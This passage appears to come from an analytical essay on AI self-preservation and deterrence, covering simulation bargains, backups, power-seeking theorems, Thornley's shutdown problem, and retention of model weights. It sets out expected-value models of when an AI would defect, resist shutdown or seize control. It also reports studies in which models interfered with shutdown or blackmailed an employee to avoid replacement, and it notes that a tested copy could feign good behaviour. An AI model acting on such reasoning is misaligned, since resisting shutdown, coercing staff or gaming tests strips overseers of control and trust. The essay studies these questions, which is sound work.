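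The objection may also be that it is unfair to punish a machine for goals its makers gave it. A participant in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* similarly complained that people who carried out Nelson's idea would be creating intelligent observers in order to punish the ones that misbehaved, which is close to what they condemn in a hostile AI. This is a reason not to use such threats, even if they would work.

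### When a threat of destruction works

Suppose an AI can comply with its developers or defect. Defecting gives it 10 units of utility, whether or not it is later destroyed, but raises its chance of destruction from 5% to 25%. If it values continuing to exist at V and being destroyed at 0, complying is worth 0.95 × V and defecting is worth 0.75 × V + 10.

| Value of continuing | Value of complying | Value of defecting | Better choice |
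|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 85 | comply |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | tie |
| 40 | 38 | 40 | defect |

If defecting gains an AI 10 but raises its risk of destruction by 20 percentage points, an AI that values continuing at 100 complies, because it would lose 20 in expectation. An AI that values continuing at 40 would lose only 8, so it defects.

Neither AI would choose differently if it also valued having been created, because that value is the same whichever option it takes. The same is true of the machine that could repay its builder.

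The developers could still change the second AI's mind by offering it something else it wants. A reward worth 3 units would raise the value of complying from 38 to 41, which is more than the AI can get by defecting. If the AI cared about its goals but not about surviving, the developers could threaten to retrain it to have different goals, and V would then be the value of keeping its current ones.

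The threat works only if complying makes the AI safer. If the developers were going to delete it next week anyway, the threat of deletion would give it no reason to behave until then. A high risk under both options also weakens the threat. If complying carried a 20% risk of destruction instead of 5%, even the AI that valued continuing at 100 would lose only 5 by defecting, so it would defect. People who want to deter an AI by threatening to destroy it therefore also have to be able to reassure it that complying will make it safer.

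### Threatening an AI that people can't control

Developers can threaten an AI only while they can still carry out the threat. The online essay *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes an AI whose developers could still shut it down. A reckless competitor is two months away from building a second AI that would destroy both the first AI and humanity. Because the first AI wants to survive, it has a strong incentive to offer its developers a deal in which they let it become far more intelligent and it later shares the universe's resources with them. But once it is that intelligent, nobody can punish it for keeping everything, so its wish to survive gives it no reason to honour the deal.

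Nelson's proposal tries to solve this problem by having people in a different possible world carry out the punishment. The AI might then comply even if nobody in its own world could punish it, but only if it thought it might be in the simulation and cared about what happened there. Nelson's AI would care because a calculation is just as real in a simulation as anywhere else. A paperclip maximiser might not count simulated paperclips, in which case it would have nothing to lose there.

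*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) changes the reward to deal with this. In this version, a successful human civilisation in the far future simulates many societies that are about to lose control of an AI. If a simulated AI leaves the humans on its Earth alone, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. An AI that harms them gets, at best, a computer to run on. If q is the AI's probability that it is simulated, an AI that spares humanity gains 10 × q planets on average and loses 1 − q, because it gives up the Earth if its world is real. Sparing humanity is therefore worthwhile if q is above one eleventh, or about 9%.

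Matolcsi also requires the AI to rewrite itself so that it can never harm the humans, and to do so before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it waited and learned that its world was real, it would gain nothing by sparing them.

He suggests different terms for an AI that cares only about its own survival. If it replaced itself with a successor that shared human values, the civilisation would guarantee its survival. If it merely left people alone, it would have a 50% chance, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25%. Like the threat of destruction in the table, these terms are incentives because the AI can change its chance of surviving by acting differently.

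Matolcsi doesn't regard this as a threat. He thinks that, for most goals, a simulated AI would still be glad the civilisation had created it, and he would let even an uncooperative one retire safely to a computer. He doesn't reconcile this with switching off some of the AIs that care only about survival. His defence compares the AI's situation with never existing. That comparison may affect whether the civilisation is treating the AI fairly, but it doesn't affect the AI's choice, because the AI already exists whether or not it spares humanity.

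It is less clear that an AI would think it was in such a simulation. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, suspects that humanity's success or failure with AI is already almost settled. If failure is nearly certain, very few possible futures contain a human civilisation that could run the simulations. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider humanity's chances as they stood 200 years ago, when more outcomes were possible. The strength of his proposal therefore depends partly on how far back the AI looks, which is also true of bargains made before existence.

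Another critic thought that an AI, before looking at the outside world, would protect itself by making itself unable to understand such threats. Whether this helps the AI depends on how confident it is that its world is real. Suppose Nelson's AI would have a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it took over the Earth, and a 95% chance if it spared humanity. An AI that ignored the threat would have a 99% chance if its world was real and no chance if it was simulated. So ignoring the threat is better only if the AI is more than about 96% sure that its world is real.

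Some AIs would not respond to the threat. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog page about the proposal, lists several ways it could fail. An AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Its makers, convinced that they were not in a simulation, might have programmed it to assume the same. Or it might have an overriding goal of not letting anyone influence it through rewards or punishments. The page describes the chance of success as small but worth pursuing, given what was at stake.

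The philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a human version in 2004. Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth, learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. He can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that.

Proposals like these depend on the AI learning about them. *Message to Any Future AI* is meant to reach any AI that reads the internet early in its development, whoever builds it. It tries to persuade even a paperclip maximiser that preserving humanity is in its own interest. A message like this can appeal to almost any aim that requires the AI to keep running.

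### Copies and backups

An existing AI may be able to do something that looks much more like bringing itself into existence. Suppose its developers plan to delete it tonight, but promise to restore it from a backup in ten years if it finishes its work today. It can compare two futures, one in which a machine with its memories runs again and one in which no such machine ever does. If it wants that machine to run, the promise gives it an incentive to finish its work.

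Whether this is an incentive for the AI to bring *itself* back depends on whether the restored machine counts as the same agent. If it does, the AI can cause itself to exist again after a gap of ten years, but it first existed before the deletion. If the restored machine is a new agent with inherited memories, the AI can only cause somebody else to exist, and that new agent exists because of a choice it didn't make. In both cases, no agent brings about its own first creation.

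The new machine might not see it this way. If the developers made the backup after the AI finished its work, the new machine would remember earning its restoration and might sincerely say that it had brought itself into existence. If they made the backup the day before, it would have no memory of the deal. But the same machine would have made the choice in both cases.

An AI's preferences matter more than the correct theory of identity for predicting what it will do. An AI might accept that a restored machine would be a different agent and still want that machine to exist, as a parent might want a child to survive. It might also not care whether the machine is restored, even if it accepts that the machine would be the same agent.

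Backups also make threats of destruction weaker. In the earlier example, an AI that valued continuing at 100 lost 20 by defecting. Suppose there is a probability r that someone will restore it after its destruction, and that it values being restored just as much as never having been destroyed. Its loss is then

0.20 × 100 × (1 − r),

which is less than the 10 it gains by defecting if r is above 50%. Developers who wanted to deter it would have to destroy its backups too. But if it didn't care about the restored machine, it would still lose the full 20, and the backups would make no difference.

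Copies running at the same time have a similar effect. Suppose ten copies share a value of 100 equally, and each cares about all ten. If one copy defects and only that copy risks destruction, the group's expected loss is 20% of 10, or 2, and its gain is 10. To deter the defection, the developers would have to threaten to shut down the other copies as well. An AI that cared only about the copy making the choice, and valued that copy's survival at 100, would comply without any threat to the others.

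An AI could also counter Nelson's threat by running many simulations of itself in the same situation. These would outnumber Nelson's simulations, so the AI might conclude that it was probably in one of its own. *Adam Elga on deterrence* lists this as a possibility for an AI that follows something like EDT.

Developers today run many copies of the same trained language model at once, and they test some copies before deciding whether to release the model. If a copy being tested thought of all the others as itself, it would have an incentive to appear well behaved, because its behaviour could determine how many of them ever run.

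### Successors with the same goals

A paperclip maximiser would not object to being replaced by a successor that made just as many paperclips. If the successor took over its factories, destroying the original would not punish it, but destroying the successor would punish it severely, even if the original survived. So a threat against this AI would have to target its goal of making paperclips.

An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake might resist replacement by a more capable successor with identical goals, even though the successor would achieve more of them. If the AI cared about both its survival and its other goals, it might accept Matolcsi's deal, in which it builds a second AI that shares human values and the second AI protects it in return.

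An upgrade can raise the same question. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* treats a weak AI and the superintelligence it develops into as, in effect, different people. It compares them to a four-year-old and the adult that child becomes, who no longer feels bound by the child's promises. A weak AI that shares this view may not regard becoming a superintelligence as surviving, so an upgrade might not attract it. One that rejects the view may accept the upgrade and sincerely promise something that the later AI has no intention of doing. A developer who wants to reward or threaten an AI over several generations therefore needs to know which later systems the AI cares about.

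### Why so many goals require staying on

The AI in the worked example simply assigned a value to continuing. Many writers expect AIs to value continuing even if nobody designs them to. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that many different goals would give an AI a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can achieve more if it keeps running. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes the same point by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

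Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) summarises their result as showing that, in a broad class of environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid states that cut off future options, such as shutdown. Suppose, for example, that a robot can reach any of nine outcomes if it stays on, but only one if it shuts down. If someone assigns rewards to the ten outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so 90% of the possible reward functions favour staying on.

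Developers don't pick goals at random, however, so we can't infer how likely a particular AI is to resist shutdown from a result about most reward functions. Resisting shutdown also doesn't necessarily lead to disaster. Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that critics can challenge several other steps in the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe. For example, they can deny that anyone able to build such powerful systems would have a strong incentive to do so.

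Saklakov also works out when avoiding shutdown is worth the cost. In his model, an AI earns a reward of r at each step, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can permanently remove this risk by seizing control, which costs it C and that step's reward. It multiplies the value of each later step by a discount factor γ, so a γ close to 1 means that it is patient. Seizing control is better when

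γr / (1 − γ) − C > r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

The left side is the value of running forever after seizing control, and the right side is the value of running until someone shuts it down. With r at 1, p at 1% and γ at 0.99, seizing control is worth 99 − C and cooperating is worth about 50.3, so the AI would seize control to escape a 1% risk of shutdown if C were below about 48.7. With γ at 0.9, seizing control is worth 9 − C and cooperating is worth about 9.2, so the AI would cooperate even if C were 0 and it lost only one step by seizing control.

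In the model, an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If failure led to immediate destruction, the patient AI would try only if its chance of success were above about 51%, even with C at zero. An AI that wants to keep running may therefore have a reason to disempower people unless they can defeat it, in which case it may have a reason to obey them.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley asks whether developers can build a useful AI that doesn't interfere with its own off switch. He contrasts a powerful AI with MuZero, a game-playing program whose preferences about shutdown don't matter because it doesn't know anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it if it did.

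In the setting for his first theorem, an AI can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Its choice affects only how likely they are to press the button. Suppose that chance is 30% if the AI leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 60% if it tries to cause one. The table gives the expected value of each option when continuing to run is worth 100.

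| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Prevent | Cause | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 88 | 96 | 76 | prevent |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | all tie |
| 120 | 106 | 102 | 112 | cause |

The AI has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button only if it values shutting down exactly as much as continuing to run. Thornley's first theorem, which also covers some agents without numerical utilities, shows that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and that an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to make them press it. The theorem assumes that the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available, and that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices.

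According to the second theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Suppose a developer makes an AI value shutting down now exactly as much as running for another year. If a new customer then makes the next year slightly more profitable, the AI will prefer to keep running. According to the third theorem, an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient it is, the greater the sacrifices it will make.

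Each theorem depends on conditions, and Thornley regards the theorems as a guide to which condition developers might be able to break. None of the theorems requires the AI to value its own existence. They have no counterpart for creation, because nobody can offer an AI a button that controls whether it was ever built.

### An AI with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley has since proposed violating the condition that an agent's preferences are complete, by training AIs to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. Such an AI might prefer making twelve paperclips in a year to making ten in a year, but it would have no preference between a one-year life and a two-year life, however many paperclips it made in either.

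This differs from valuing the two equally, because slightly improving one doesn't create a preference for it. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. This would be impossible if the flavours had numerical values, since pistachio would have to equal both kinds of mint. The pattern is fairly common in people, and in Thornley's AI it would hold for any improvement, however large.

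With some further conditions, he argues, such an AI would act as though it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. It would still try to achieve its goals within each possible length of life, but would not give up anything to make one length more likely than another. Since resisting shutdown usually uses resources, it would have a reason not to resist.

To train an AI in this way, developers would reward it less if it kept choosing lives of the same length, and would prevent it from remembering which lengths it had already chosen. It would then learn to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and his colleagues report that the method worked well in simple agents. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the method would work in a large language model with much more complicated goals.

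Threatening to destroy this kind of AI also wouldn't deter it. In the worked example, it would ignore the increase in risk from 5% to 25% and consider only the 10 units it would gain by defecting, so it would defect however long it might otherwise have run. The developers could still shut it down, because it would have no incentive to stop them. They could also deter it with a penalty that applied while it was running, such as taking away 11 units of whatever it wanted. So the incentive from continued existence depends on how the developers train the AI, and they could remove that incentive while leaving others in place.

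### What current models do

Thornley cites tests from 2022 in which language models sometimes said they wanted to avoid shutdown because it would prevent them from achieving their goals. A model can say this without acting on it, so later researchers gave models tasks and watched what they did.

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave language models simple tasks and told them that a shutdown might interrupt their work. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish their tasks, in some cases even when explicitly told to allow it. How often they did so varied greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instructions.

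Working with the AI developer Anthropic the same year, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. When a model learned that the firm planned to replace it, it sometimes tried to blackmail the employee responsible. Some models did this even when the replacement didn't conflict with the goal the researchers had given them.

It is hard to tell what the models wanted in these tests, if they wanted anything. A model that stops a shutdown to finish its task behaves as Omohundro predicted, but it might have learned in training that finishing tasks earns reward, without having any view about its own future. The scenarios were artificial, and a model may have treated them as fiction. Developers have released much more capable models since 2025, so the rates in these studies may not apply to current ones. Still, the studies are evidence that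 a threat of shutdown or replacement can change what a model does, which is what the reply to the objector requires.

### Removing the threat of deletion

Developers can also try to make shutdown less threatening. One online commenter suggested promising never to delete an AI, only to slow it down or archive it, so that it would have less reason to resist. Anthropic made a similar promise in November 2025, saying it would keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company existed. It did not promise to keep the old models running. One reason it gave for the policy was that some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

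The effect of promising a model storage instead of deletion depends on how much the model values storage. Suppose it values running at 100 and deletion at 0, and could reduce its chance of retirement by 20 percentage points by giving up something it values at 10. If retirement means deletion, resisting gains it 20, which is more than it gives up, so it resists. If retirement means storage, which it values at 60 because someone might run it again, resisting gains it only 20% of 40, or 8, so it accepts retirement. But a model that cared only about finishing its work might value storage at 0, since a stored model does no work, and the promise would not affect its choice.

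The same promise weakens retirement as a punishment. In the worked example, an AI that valued continuing at 100 complied because it would lose 20 from the extra risk if it defected. If the developers would store it instead of destroying it, and it valued storage at 60, it would lose only 8 from that risk and gain 10 by defecting. It would therefore defect, even though it would no longer give up 10 to avoid retirement. Developers could restore the deterrent by storing only the models that behaved well, but a model that expected them to delete it would again have a reason to resist. Anthropic's promise does not depend on how a model behaves, so it weakens the deterrent but also gives models less reason to resist.
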